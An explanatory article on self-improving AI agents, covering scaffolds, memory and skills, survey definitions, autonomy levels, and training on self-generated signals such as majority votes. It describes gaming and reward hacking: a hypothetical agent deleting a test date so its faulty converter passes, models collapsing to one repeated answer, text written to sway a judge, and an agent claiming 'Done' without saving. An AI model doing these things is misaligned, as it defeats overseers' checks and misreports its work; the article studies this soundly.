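# Self-improving AI agents: how they learn from experience, and why their updates are hard to control

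## What is a self-improving AI agent made of?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses the results to decide what to do next. A self-improving agent also uses this experience to make lasting changes to itself, so that it handles later tasks differently. It may change the numbers inside the language model that does its reasoning, or it may change the instructions, notes, tools and code around that model.

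The idea of self-improving machines is older than language models. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines able to design more capable machines, and in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that generates and tests modified versions of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, points out that earlier systems had to search for useful changes among low-level instructions or raw network weights. An agent built on a language model can instead write the change in English or Python.

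Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's billing software, which stores dates as the year followed by the day of the year, so 7 October 2026 is 2026280. On Monday the agent writes a function that expects 2026-10-07. The tests fail, and the agent spends twenty minutes working out the format from the error messages and fixing the function. On Tuesday a programmer gives it a different task in the same project, and it writes 2026-10-07 again. The agent could repeat this mistake every working day for a year, where a new employee would make it only once or twice, unless some part of the agent changes.

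### The model and its parameters

The core of a self-improving AI agent is a foundation model, a very large neural network (usually a language model) trained on a broad range of data. It takes text as input and produces text that is likely to follow. It computes this output using billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, written together as θ.

Training means adjusting θ. The developer chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the wanted output. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, so training moves each parameter a small distance the opposite way, then repeats this many times on fresh batches of examples. One step of this procedure, gradient descent, is

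θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; B)

where L is the loss, B the batch of examples, ∇ the gradient and η the size of the step. Ren and colleagues give the same rule for an agent that trains on examples of its own making. In the date case the batches would hold coding tasks from the billing project with correctly written dates, and each step would make the correct version slightly more probable. Nobody could afterwards point to the parameter that holds the date format, because the change spreads thinly over a great many of them.

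Reinforcement learning replaces the worked examples with a score. The model attempts a task, and a program or a person scores the attempt (for example, 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they fail). Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Why the model needs a scaffold

Ordinary use of a foundation model does not change θ. The model is stateless, so each call starts with only the same θ and the input text. A discovery made on Monday can affect Tuesday's output only if it is included in Tuesday's input.

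Other software, called the scaffold or harness, therefore has to carry information forward. It assembles the input, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a command such as "run the tests", the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this process until the task is finished.

Ren and colleagues write the agent's configuration, the part that persists from one task to the next, as a pair:

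A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here Σ is the scaffold, and the four letters stand for prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

The prompts p are standing instructions. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, programmers keep these in a text file named CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of every session. Anthropic recommends adding to this file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, as happened in the billing project on Tuesday.

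Memory, m, is what the agent has stored from earlier work and the rules for writing and retrieving it. T is the set of tools, such as a file editor, a test runner or perhaps a custom date converter, and the formats for calling them. The control logic, g, is everything else, such as the order in which things run and the limits on what the agent may do. For example, Claude Code has "hooks", which are commands that the scaffold runs at fixed moments regardless of what the model writes. A hook could run before each commit (the step that saves a change to the project's history) and reject any code with a date in the wrong format. Anthropic says that the model receives CLAUDE.md and the memory notes as context and isn't guaranteed to follow them strictly, so a rule that must hold every time belongs in a hook or a permission setting.

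In practice, the four parts overlap. A prompt line and a memory entry both end up as text in the model's input, and they differ mostly in who writes them. Hermes Agent, from the AI laboratory Nous Research, has both. The laboratory's *Which File Does What?* distinguishes a personality file that the user edits from a user profile that the agent fills in. Skills also overlap with other parts. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* defines a skill for the company's coding agent Codex as a package of instructions and resources for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. The scaffold loads the full skill only when a task calls for it. A skill for the billing project's dates might contain a paragraph of explanation and a conversion script, so part of it would work like a prompt and part like a tool. Ren and colleagues account for this overlap by treating a skill as a reusable change to the agent that can sit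 in any part of the configuration, including θ.

### What the agent holds only while it works

During a task the agent also has an execution state, X: the conversation so far, the current plan, the error messages it has just received. The scaffold usually discards or resets X when the task ends. Ren and colleagues express the agent's behaviour as a policy, which in slightly simplified notation is

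π(a | X; θ, Σ)

This is the probability that the agent takes action a, given X, when its configuration is (θ, Σ). It depends on X, θ and Σ. On Monday afternoon the agent wrote correct dates because the error messages were in X. On Tuesday morning it repeated the mistake because X had started afresh, although θ and Σ were unchanged. If the programmer adds a line about the format to p on Tuesday evening, the agent will probably write correct dates on Wednesday, even with the same θ and a fresh X. A different model might follow that line less reliably. A test of the model alone is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

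The difference between X and m confuses users. Hermes copies its memory into the model's input once, at the start of a session. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that an entry saved during the session goes to disk immediately but does not appear in that part of the input until the next session. A user may also tell the agent to remember something, receive the answer "Done", and find the next day that the agent has no record of it. According to Nous Research, the usual cause is that the model wrote the answer, which is part of X, without calling the memory tool that would have changed m, and small models do this often.

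An agent can lose information even before a task ends. When a conversation in Claude Code grows long, the scaffold can condense it, and an instruction given only in the conversation may drop out. An instruction in the project's main CLAUDE.md file survives because the scaffold then rereads that file from disk.

### Four places to put the lesson

The date lesson could go into a prompt line, a memory entry, a tool that converts dates, or the parameters. Ren and colleagues describe updates to θ as slow, costly and global, and updates to Σ as faster, easier to reverse and open to inspection. They offer this as a generalisation about the field and not as a measurement. For the billing project it works out roughly as follows. (A token is the word or piece of a word in which models process text and companies charge for it.)

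| Place | Cost | Speed | Reach | Legibility | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line (p) | A sentence to write, plus a few tokens of input from then on | Next session | Every task in the project | Plain text | Delete the line |
| Memory entry (m) | Similar, but the agent does the writing | Usually next session | Tasks for which the scaffold loads the entry | Plain text | Delete the entry |
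| Date converter (T) | Writing and testing code | As soon as the code works | Tasks in which the agent calls it | Code that a programmer can read and test | Remove it, and repair whatever relies on it |
| Parameters (θ) | Training examples, computing time, access to the weights | After a training run | Potentially every task in every project | No readable trace of the lesson | Restore an earlier copy of θ, and lose everything learned since |

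A prompt line is probably the obvious choice for a single lesson, but each added line can weaken the others, even though it is no harder to write. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more of the input and the model follows them less well. It also warns that when two instructions conflict, the model may follow either.

An agent that relies on memory might not write the lesson down at all. Claude Code's automatic notes are supposed to include the user's corrections and leave out anything the agent could work out from the code, including debugging fixes. The date format is visible in the code, so by Anthropic's description the agent should save nothing if it discovered the format alone on Monday, but should save the correction if a programmer typed "we don't write dates like that here". Hermes is meant to save project conventions as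 well as corrections, but its notes file is limited to 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries. Once the file is full, adding an entry produces an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove old entries to make room.

Ren and colleagues write in the survey that scaffold updates avoid the risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. They also write that moving lessons out of the parameters "does not eliminate forgetting" and brings new failures, such as poisoned memories and tools whose meaning drifts. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns only θ. An agent that deletes the date entry to make room for a note about the test server has forgotten the date format, even though θ has not changed.

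A converter is more dependable than a prompt line in one respect. The date 7 October is day 280 in 2026 but day 281 in 2028, a leap year. A model with only the prompt line has to redo this arithmetic each time and may occasionally make a mistake. A correct converter gives the right answer every time the agent calls it, though the agent does have to call it. A converter that ignores leap years is wrong for every date from 1 March onward in a leap year. Ren and colleagues bring out a more theoretical difference by comparison with classical reinforcement learning, which assumes a fixed set of actions and improves the choice among them. Adding a tool enlarges that set, so the agent faces a different decision problem.

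θ is a poor place to store this particular lesson. The company may have no access to the weights, a training run would cost far more than writing down the sentence, and the agent's next project may well use ordinary dates, in which case the new habit would do harm. But a lesson stored in θ takes up no room in the input, and the agent trains on it once and benefits on every later task. θ therefore suits lessons that apply widely, such as "look at how a project stores dates before writing code that handles them", better than facts about one company's software, such as "this project writes 7 October 2026 as 2026280".

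### Agents that already keep their own notes

Some widely used products now do some of this. Claude Code's automatic memory is on in local sessions unless the user turns it off. Codex can build memory files in the background from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Memories* describes this feature as off by default and recommends keeping rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file or in the project's documentation.

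Hermes goes further, since it also writes its own skills. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* advertises it as "the self-improving AI agent" and claims that it becomes more capable the longer it runs. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and a description of how an agent writes skills doesn't show that the skills help. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent has standing instructions to record a procedure when it has worked out a multi-step task worth repeating, when it has run into errors and found a way to resolve them, or when the user has corrected it. The date problem would meet the second condition and possibly the third. The agent can then revise or delete these files, and a background review that runs after it has replied can also change them.

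All of these features change Σ but not θ, so their results are text files that anyone with access to the machine can open. They take effect in Hermes by default without anyone having to read them. Users can turn on an approval step that holds each new skill or memory entry until a person accepts it. Otherwise, they see at most a short notice that something has changed. Nous Research also tells users not to let two agents share a memory directory, because each would build on the other's entries, producing "state neither of them (nor you) authored".

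## What counts as self-improvement?

Claude Code and Hermes write notes that change their own behaviour, and Nous Research calls Hermes self-improving for that reason. Whether the name fits depends on the definition, and the field has several. Ren and colleagues give the most explicit one. They define self-improvement as a lasting change to an agent's configuration that results from the agent's own activity, and write it as

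A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, E(π_t; Σ_t, C_t))

The subscript t numbers the versions of the agent, so A_t is the current configuration (θ, Σ) and A_{t+1} is the next one. C is the task context, such as the billing project's list of tasks, a stream of user requests, or a game the agent plays against itself.

E stands for what the agent does in that context. The agent runs its policy π on C, which produces a learning signal, such as a failed test, a written critique or a draft of a better prompt. The scaffold Σ appears separately inside E, even though π already depends on it, because the agent may also examine its own scaffold, for example by rereading its standing instructions to find the line that misled it.

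The update operator, U, turns the signal into a lasting change. Until U acts, even a perfect diagnosis of the date problem is only text that will disappear with the execution state.

U receives all the versions so far, A_{1:t}, not just the current one, so it can compare a new version with earlier ones and restore an earlier one if an update makes the agent worse or breaks a rule. However, several of Ren and colleagues' later formulas for memory, tools and whole scaffolds include only the current version. Real agents also differ in whether they keep earlier versions. An agent that overwrites its memory file without keeping copies can't restore an earlier version of it.

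Most existing methods change only one half of the configuration. If only the parameters change, the formula becomes

θ_{t+1} = U_θ(θ_{1:t}, E(π_t; Σ_t, C_t)), with Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t

and if only the scaffold changes, it becomes

Σ_{t+1} = U_Σ(Σ_{1:t}, E(π_t; Σ_t, C_t)), with θ_{t+1} = θ_t

An agent could also change both its model and the prompts and tools around it. Ren and colleagues list this as an open problem, because after each failure the system would have to decide whether to reword a prompt, rewrite a tool or train the model.

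### One full cycle

Suppose the billing agent is allowed to add tools to its own scaffold. On Monday it writes a date as 2026-10-07 and the tests fail. The failure, the error messages and the agent's diagnosis are the signal. The agent then drafts a change, a function that multiplies the year by 1,000 and adds the day of the year.

This draft is not yet part of the agent. For agents that rewrite their own scaffold, Ren and colleagues describe an acceptance test V. If Σ′ is the proposed scaffold, then

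Σ_{t+1} = Σ′ if V(Σ′) = 1, and Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t otherwise

V can include unit tests, a rerun of old tasks to check that they still work, and safety checks. In this case, it runs the project's tests and then checks the agent's draft on a list of dates that the developers have already converted correctly. The draft ignores leap years, so it converts 7 October 2028 to 2028280 instead of 2028281. V rejects the draft, and the scaffold stays as it was.

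The rejected date is a new signal. The agent adds the leap-year rule and resubmits the function. It passes, and U commits it to the tools T. On Tuesday the agent can call the converter.

Completing a task and improving the agent are separate results, and a score for one is weak evidence of the other. The agent could have completed Monday's billing task by correcting the one date by hand, without producing a converter. It could also have failed the task in a way that still led to a good converter.

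### Producing the data, or making the edit

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an agent can act on itself. In the first, the agent produces material that another procedure uses. For example, a training program might use reinforcement learning to adjust the billing agent's parameters θ based on a thousand of its scored attempts. The agent's attempts influence its future parameters, but the agent doesn't choose the adjustment and may have no information that training is happening.

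In the other, the agent makes the change directly by editing a prompt, reorganising its memory or adding the converter. Its ordinary actions, such as writing a file, then also change the agent itself.

The survey matches the first way with updates to θ and the second with updates to Σ, which is a good rule of thumb with some exceptions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes "self-edits", instructions for its own training that can restructure the training material and set the size of the training steps. A training program then carries them out and changes θ. This is much closer to a direct edit than the thousand scored attempts are. Conversely, a fixed program can try dozens of prompts on an agent and keep the one with the highest score, which changes Σ without the agent editing anything.

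### Skills as stored updates

Ren and colleagues treat a skill as an update that the agent stores and can reuse, and classify skills by what the skills act on.

Some routines act on the task, such as one that creates a test invoice with a correct billing date. The agent changed when it acquired this routine, but running it a hundred times afterwards only creates more invoices and doesn't change the agent.

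Other procedures act on the agent's own configuration. The billing agent might keep a procedure like "when a project uses an unusual format, write a converter, test it on known examples and add it to the tools". Each use changes the agent again. Such a procedure may also need to run only once, like an installer, and another agent could then run the same one. Because the procedure is part of the configuration, the agent could also revise it to improve how it improves itself.

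The definition is hard to apply when agents share skills. If a second agent installs the billing agent's procedure, its configuration changes permanently, but the signal for that change came from the billing agent's failures rather than its own. One could say that the two agents form a single self-improving system, or that the second has simply received a software update. Ren and colleagues describe skills as portable between agents but don't settle which view is right.

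### Cases near the boundary

Ren and colleagues don't count it as self-improvement when an agent fails a test, reads the error message and tries again, because only the execution state has changed. Gao and colleagues do count some adaptation within a task, such as that of AdaPlanner, a 2023 system that revises its plan when the results of an action differ from what it predicted. This is hard to reconcile with their own requirement that an update have a persistent effect on the agent's policy. They avoid the contradiction by describing a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution" instead of setting a strict threshold.

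Changing the parameters doesn't always settle whether a method counts as self-improvement either. Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Test-Time Self-Improvement, in which a model that is unsure about a problem writes itself a practice example, trains on it briefly, answers, and then resets its weights. Ren and colleagues list this method under model improvement, but by their own definition it looks more like an elaborate way to retry a problem, because the change to the weights doesn't last.

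A saved note counts as self-improvement if the scaffold loads it in later sessions. It counts even if the idea came from a user, because Ren and colleagues allow the task context to be a stream of user interactions. If a programmer tells the agent "we don't write dates like that here" and the agent saves the correction, that is self-improvement by their definition. It isn't if the programmer types the same sentence into the instruction file, even though the two scaffolds might contain exactly the same words, because the definition depends on how the change came about.

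SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent, reads a repository, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again, often many times. Ren and colleagues still classify it as a baseline that doesn't self-improve, because by default it carries nothing from one task to the next. They do count Live-SWE-agent (2025), which extends its own tools while it works, as self-improving. They count ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, only if its set of tools, or its way of choosing among them, changes across tasks.

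Ren and colleagues also count reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts as self-improvement, even if people wrote the scoring rule and the training program, because the attempts come from the agent's own policy. By this definition, many models that nobody advertises as self-improving would qualify for at least part of their training. Ren and colleagues use a stricter standard in their history of the field. They classify Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which changed its play in response to feedback, as a learning system rather than a self-improving one because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. Most reinforcement learning today would not meet this standard either, since it also uses a fixed learning algorithm.

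It is less clear whether an agent counts as self-improving when engineers collect its logs, throw out the bad ones, correct others and retrain the model every few months. The data still comes from the agent, so the formula fits. But Gao and colleagues contrast self-evolution with this kind of pipeline, in which people curate the data and schedule the updates. They require some self-initiated learning, for instance an agent that detects that it is weak on dates and generates date problems for itself. The engineers' pipeline differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mostly in how much work they do by hand.

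A model might also write part of the software that trains its successor, which starts from fresh parameters. In Ren and colleagues' notation, the configuration holds only θ and Σ, and the training software belongs to U, so the old model has helped to build another agent without changing itself. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, defines the agent system more broadly, as the model, scaffold, data system, trainer and improvement mechanism. Under that definition, editing the training software changes the system itself, and the remaining question is how much of the work people did.

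### How much of it is "self"?

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, shows why self-improvement is a matter of degree. It could generate, change and test its own problem-solving rules, which in principle is more radical than anything the billing agent does. But Ren and colleagues, following Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism, note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules.

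*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* turns this into a five-level scale modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. The levels depend on whether the system can propose, apply and validate changes without people, whether it can change its own improvement mechanism, and whether its improvement carries over to other domains. The billing examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the system does itself | In the billing project |
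|---|---|---|
| L1, manual | Performs tasks in a fixed form | A programmer notices the errors and adds a converter |
| L2, assisted | Diagnoses problems and proposes changes, which people validate and apply | The agent drafts the converter and a programmer checks and installs it |
| L3, programmatic | Proposes, validates and applies changes through a mechanism that it cannot change | The agent installs the converter once it passes a fixed test procedure |
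| L4, bounded recursive | Also rewrites its improvement mechanism, within a limited domain | The agent also changes how it diagnoses errors and tests fixes in billing software |
| L5, general recursive | Does the same across broad and changing domains | Its improved way of improving also works in, say, chemistry |

In this classification, L2 is a precursor to self-improvement and L3 is the first real case. Oddly, if an agent installs its own converters and its owner then turns on an approval step, the agent drops from L3 to L2 and no longer counts as self-improving. Yet it might be just as capable and learn just as much, more slowly. Ren and colleagues take a similar view when they write that reliance on outside human oversight "fundamentally compromises" the "self" in self-improvement, though they ask researchers to report how much people intervened.

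The scale also combines breadth across domains with the ability to rewrite the improvement mechanism, though a system could have either without the other. A system with a fixed improvement mechanism that worked well in every domain would remain at L3, below one that rewrites its mechanism but works only on billing software. The levels don't measure how much a system improves, so an L4 agent may be worse at its job than an L2 agent with a good programmer.

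Gao and colleagues sort methods, instead of ranking them, by what changes (the model, the context, the tools or the architecture), when it changes (during a task or between tasks), how (through rewards, by imitating good examples, or by selection within a population of agents) and where (in general-purpose agents or in a field such as coding or medicine). The date converter is a change to a coding agent's tools, made between tasks in response to test results. This description is more useful than "L3" to someone who wants to build such a system, but it doesn't include whether a person approved the converter, which the levels are meant to show.

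*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes safety in its definition. A self-evolving agent continuously optimises its components with the goal of adapting "while preserving safety and enhancing performance". The survey adds three laws modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. An agent must stay safe and stable during any modification. Subject to that, it must preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks. It may optimise itself autonomously only if it meets both requirements. The survey describes this as a long-term goal that the systems of 2025 were still far from reaching.

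They also describe four stages in the field's development: a model that developers train and then freeze, a model that they update after deployment, several agents working together, and a population of agents that keeps refining itself. The billing agent has no obvious place in this scheme because it refines its own scaffold but works alone. A human approval step that catches a dangerous update serves Fang and colleagues' first law, but it lowers the agent's level on the five-level scale.

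### What the formula leaves open

Despite the name, Ren and colleagues' formula does not guarantee an improvement, because the new configuration that U returns may be better, worse or no different. The acceptance test V can reject a bad update only if its checks expose the fault. If the developers' list had held only dates from 2026, the first converter would have passed, and the agent would have written wrong dates for ten months of 2028. An agent with no acceptance test also fits the general formula, and U then commits whatever the agent writes.

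Gao and colleagues write an update as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the agent system, τ the trajectory and r the feedback. Their objective is to find the f that gives the highest total utility over a sequence of tasks. This objective describes a good f but doesn't show that any particular f meets it. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* goes further and includes better capabilities in its definition, though a single change need not help immediately. On a strict reading, nobody could then call an agent self-improving before measuring it over many updates. The looser definition is more practical because researchers can identify the kind of system first, then measure how much it improves, if at all.

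The formula also doesn't specify who sets the goal, the test and the limits. Gao and colleagues place the goals and the reward function in the environment, outside the part that f rewrites, although they also allow feedback that the agent generates itself, such as its own confidence in an answer. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* describes a five-part system in which the data system supplies evaluation data and the trainer can contain evaluation criteria and verifiers. An L3 system may change both the data system and the trainer, so it could alter what its scores mean while its improvement mechanism stays fixed.

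Ren and colleagues recommend separating whatever proposes an update from whatever accepts it, because a system that does both can confirm its own choices. Their definition doesn't require this separation. If the billing agent had permission to edit the list of test dates, it could delete 7 October 2028 and resubmit the converter that failed. V would return 1, U would commit the change, and the result would still be self-improvement under the formula.

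## Where do the signals for an update come from, and when do they mislead?

The billing agent will accept a wrong converter if its list of test dates is wrong, and every other signal an agent learns from can mislead it in the same way. Ren and colleagues sort these signals into three families: examples that the model generates, its evaluations of its own outputs, and the outcomes of acting in an environment. They apply this scheme to updates of the parameters θ, but an agent can use most of the same signals to change its prompts, memory or tools. The families differ in how much information they bring from outside the model, which largely determines how they mislead the agent.

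### Three families of signals

When a model learns from generated examples, it writes both the exercises and the solutions. The billing agent might write 500 small date problems with worked answers, and a training program would then make such answers more likely. A person may supply a few examples to start from, but the rest comes from what the model absorbed in its original training, so the typical error is one the model already makes. If it tends to forget leap years, some of the 500 solutions will contain that mistake, and training will strengthen the habit. Filtering the solutions helps most when the filter adds outside information. A unit test does this, but keeping the solutions the model produces most consistently does not.

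When a model evaluates its own outputs, the signal may be a score against written criteria, the agreement among several answers, or a critique with a revised version. In Constitutional AI, an early example that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model ranks answers according to a list of written principles, and these rankings are used to train a second model that supplies the rewards. People contribute the principles, but only the model checks whether a given answer meets them. The signal typically misleads when the model, as judge, misses the same kind of mistake it makes as author.

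The outcomes of an agent's actions provide the most new information. When the agent runs its code, a test may fail for reasons that appear nowhere in the model's training data. Ren and colleagues' examples include Agent-RLVR, which trains coding agents on unit-test results, and Absolute Zero, in which a model invents its own tasks but its solutions are checked by running code. These signals typically mislead when the check measures something other than what people wanted. They can also lack detail, since a forty-step task may yield a single pass or fail that doesn't show which step went wrong.

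### Why a model can learn from its own output

A model can learn from itself even when no new information enters. The usual explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check a proposed answer takes seconds. If a model writes many answers and can pick out the good ones better than chance, training on its picks moves its typical answer closer to its best ones.

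Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that checks them. In self-improvement, they are the same model. J(f) is the average true score of f's answers. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, and w converts that score into a weight, for example 1 for a score of 8 or more and 0 otherwise. With these weights, the first term is the average true score of the answers that pass the check.

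Suppose the billing agent writes 100 converters, of which 40 are correct. It keeps the 50 it rates highest, and 30 of these are correct. Accuracy is 60% among the converters it kept and 40% among all 100, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If only 20 of the 50 were correct, the gap would be zero, and training on them would not make the agent more accurate. Even when the gap is positive, the training step also has to reproduce the quality of the filtered answers.

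Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models, generating 128 answers per question and checking each answer once. On two sets of math problems, the smallest models had almost no positive gap, even though some of their answers were right. With the more stable checking methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

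The type of task also mattered. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, presumably because a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, but this helps only models that can do the checking. On 288 small puzzles, only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, gained anything substantial. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its own answers added 17 percentage points, while the version with 7 billion gained nothing.

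Repeating the process brought diminishing returns. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' usual answers improved, but a large sample of their answers became less likely to include a correct one, so they had lost some rare correct answers. Song and colleagues found that part of the first-round gain in two models came from formatting answers as the grader expected.

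The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but a later review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, still describes self-refinement in text as saturating within a few rounds and identifies unreliable internal evaluation as the main bottleneck. Training on majority votes, which researchers began to pursue seriously in 2025, brought more improvement before problems appeared.

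### What a majority vote can and can't do

A vote is the simplest way for a model to check itself. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer wins. If there are two possible answers and each of N samples is independently correct with probability p, then for odd N the chance of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

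where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and notes that P approaches 1 as N grows, provided that p is above 0.5.

If each of five sampled answers has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct, the chances of getting exactly three, four and five correct answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is correct 68% of the time. With p = 0.4, the majority is correct 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when the model is usually right, but lowers it when the model is usually wrong.

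Independence is a strong assumption. If all five samples followed the same line of reasoning, they would all be right or all be wrong, and voting would leave a 60% model at 60%. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which again averages 60%. Voting over five samples raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, for a new average of about 58%. The samples are independent within each question, but a hard question lowers the chance that each of the five is right.

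Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win a vote without a majority. With 30% of the votes, it wins if the other 70% are scattered over many wrong answers, but loses if 40% go to the same wrong answer.

### Training on the majority's answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to set the reward. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 responses from the model to each question that comes without an answer, and treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Reinforcement learning then updates θ on half of the responses, and the updated model generates the responses for the next vote.

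The method was tested on questions from two American mathematics competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after training. Numbers ending in B give each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
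| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Each model trained on the same questions it was tested on, but without seeing the answers. After training on one question set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the others. More surprisingly, a smaller Qwen model ended up more than 20 points above its initial majority vote on AMC, so it had done more than learn to repeat that vote.

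Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 180, but of 64 responses, 10 give 204, 4 give 180 and 50 are scattered over other wrong answers. The vote wrongly picks 204, but the 50 scattered responses still receive 0, as they should, so 78% of the rewards are correct. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

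The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because the 14 incorrect rewards in the example push the model towards 204 and away from 180, and these determine which answer the model ends up giving. The method probably works because the model learns something from the questions with correct votes that carries over to the rest.

Some of the gain may come from learning to finish promptly and state an answer clearly, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one, which suggests that something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest level, and its average response there had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest level, its score rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists other possible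 explanations for gains from training without labels, including test questions already in the model's training data, and says the conditions under which such training works are unsettled.

Outside information still helped where it was available. *Learning on the Job* (2025) compared majority-vote training with training on the most relevant tasks from an existing collection. Qwen3-8B scored higher on most of the tests after training on the relevant tasks, and it scored highest on every mathematics test after training on those tasks first and then by majority vote.

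### When agreement replaces correctness

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used much the same procedure, but for longer and on larger sets of problems. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and another on the correct answers, then tested both on competition problems that neither had trained on. At first the two copies improved at about the same rate. On two of the three training sets, the self-trained copy's best score was roughly double its starting score and matched the best score of the copy trained on correct answers.

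DAPO, with 17,398 problems, was the hardest of the three. On it, the self-trained model peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at 75% of the performance the other model eventually reached. Then its accuracy on the test problems collapsed while its reward shot up. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

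This behaviour earns the maximum reward, because the reward depends only on agreement and a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Training raises the reward in whatever way is easiest. Early on, solving problems correctly makes answers agree more often, but on hard problems it eventually becomes easier to give the same answer every time than to solve them. This is a form of reward hacking, which doesn't require any intention to cheat.

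*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same collapse, with sharp declines in three other Qwen models. With its alternative method, which compares answers across rephrased versions of the same question, voting accuracy stayed stable.

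Zuo and colleagues saw no such collapse in their main results, perhaps because their question sets were much smaller. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer for nearly every question. That left nothing more to reward, so training stalled without doing harm. They conjecture that training on thousands of fresh questions keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

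They also tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked well. A validation set of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find the peak.
- Taking all the votes once from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable and performed about as well as updating them throughout.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. The model's own level of agreement was good enough to identify that third.

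Early stopping needs some correct answers from outside. Training on fixed votes or on easy problems doesn't, but fixed votes preserve the original model's mistakes, and easy problems leave out the problems the model most needs to learn.

### Judges, tests and simulators

Voting requires answers that match exactly, so for essays, plans or customer replies the signal often comes from a judge, a model that scores outputs. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score for every model was 10. Such scores are too generous, and they provide little training signal because good and bad answers receive the same mark. When comparing pairs of answers, the models preferred the first one 56% of the time on average, a bias that Song and colleagues consider too small to be critical.

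A judge's slight bias toward the first answer mostly adds noise if the order is random. A consistent bias toward, say, long or confident answers is much worse in training than in a one-off comparison, because it pushes every update in the same direction. The model being trained will gradually produce more of whatever the judge scores highly. Ren and colleagues warn that ambiguous criteria or biased judges may reward superficial compliance. A judge that reads text also has an unusual weakness, because the agent can write text that influences the verdict without improving the work.

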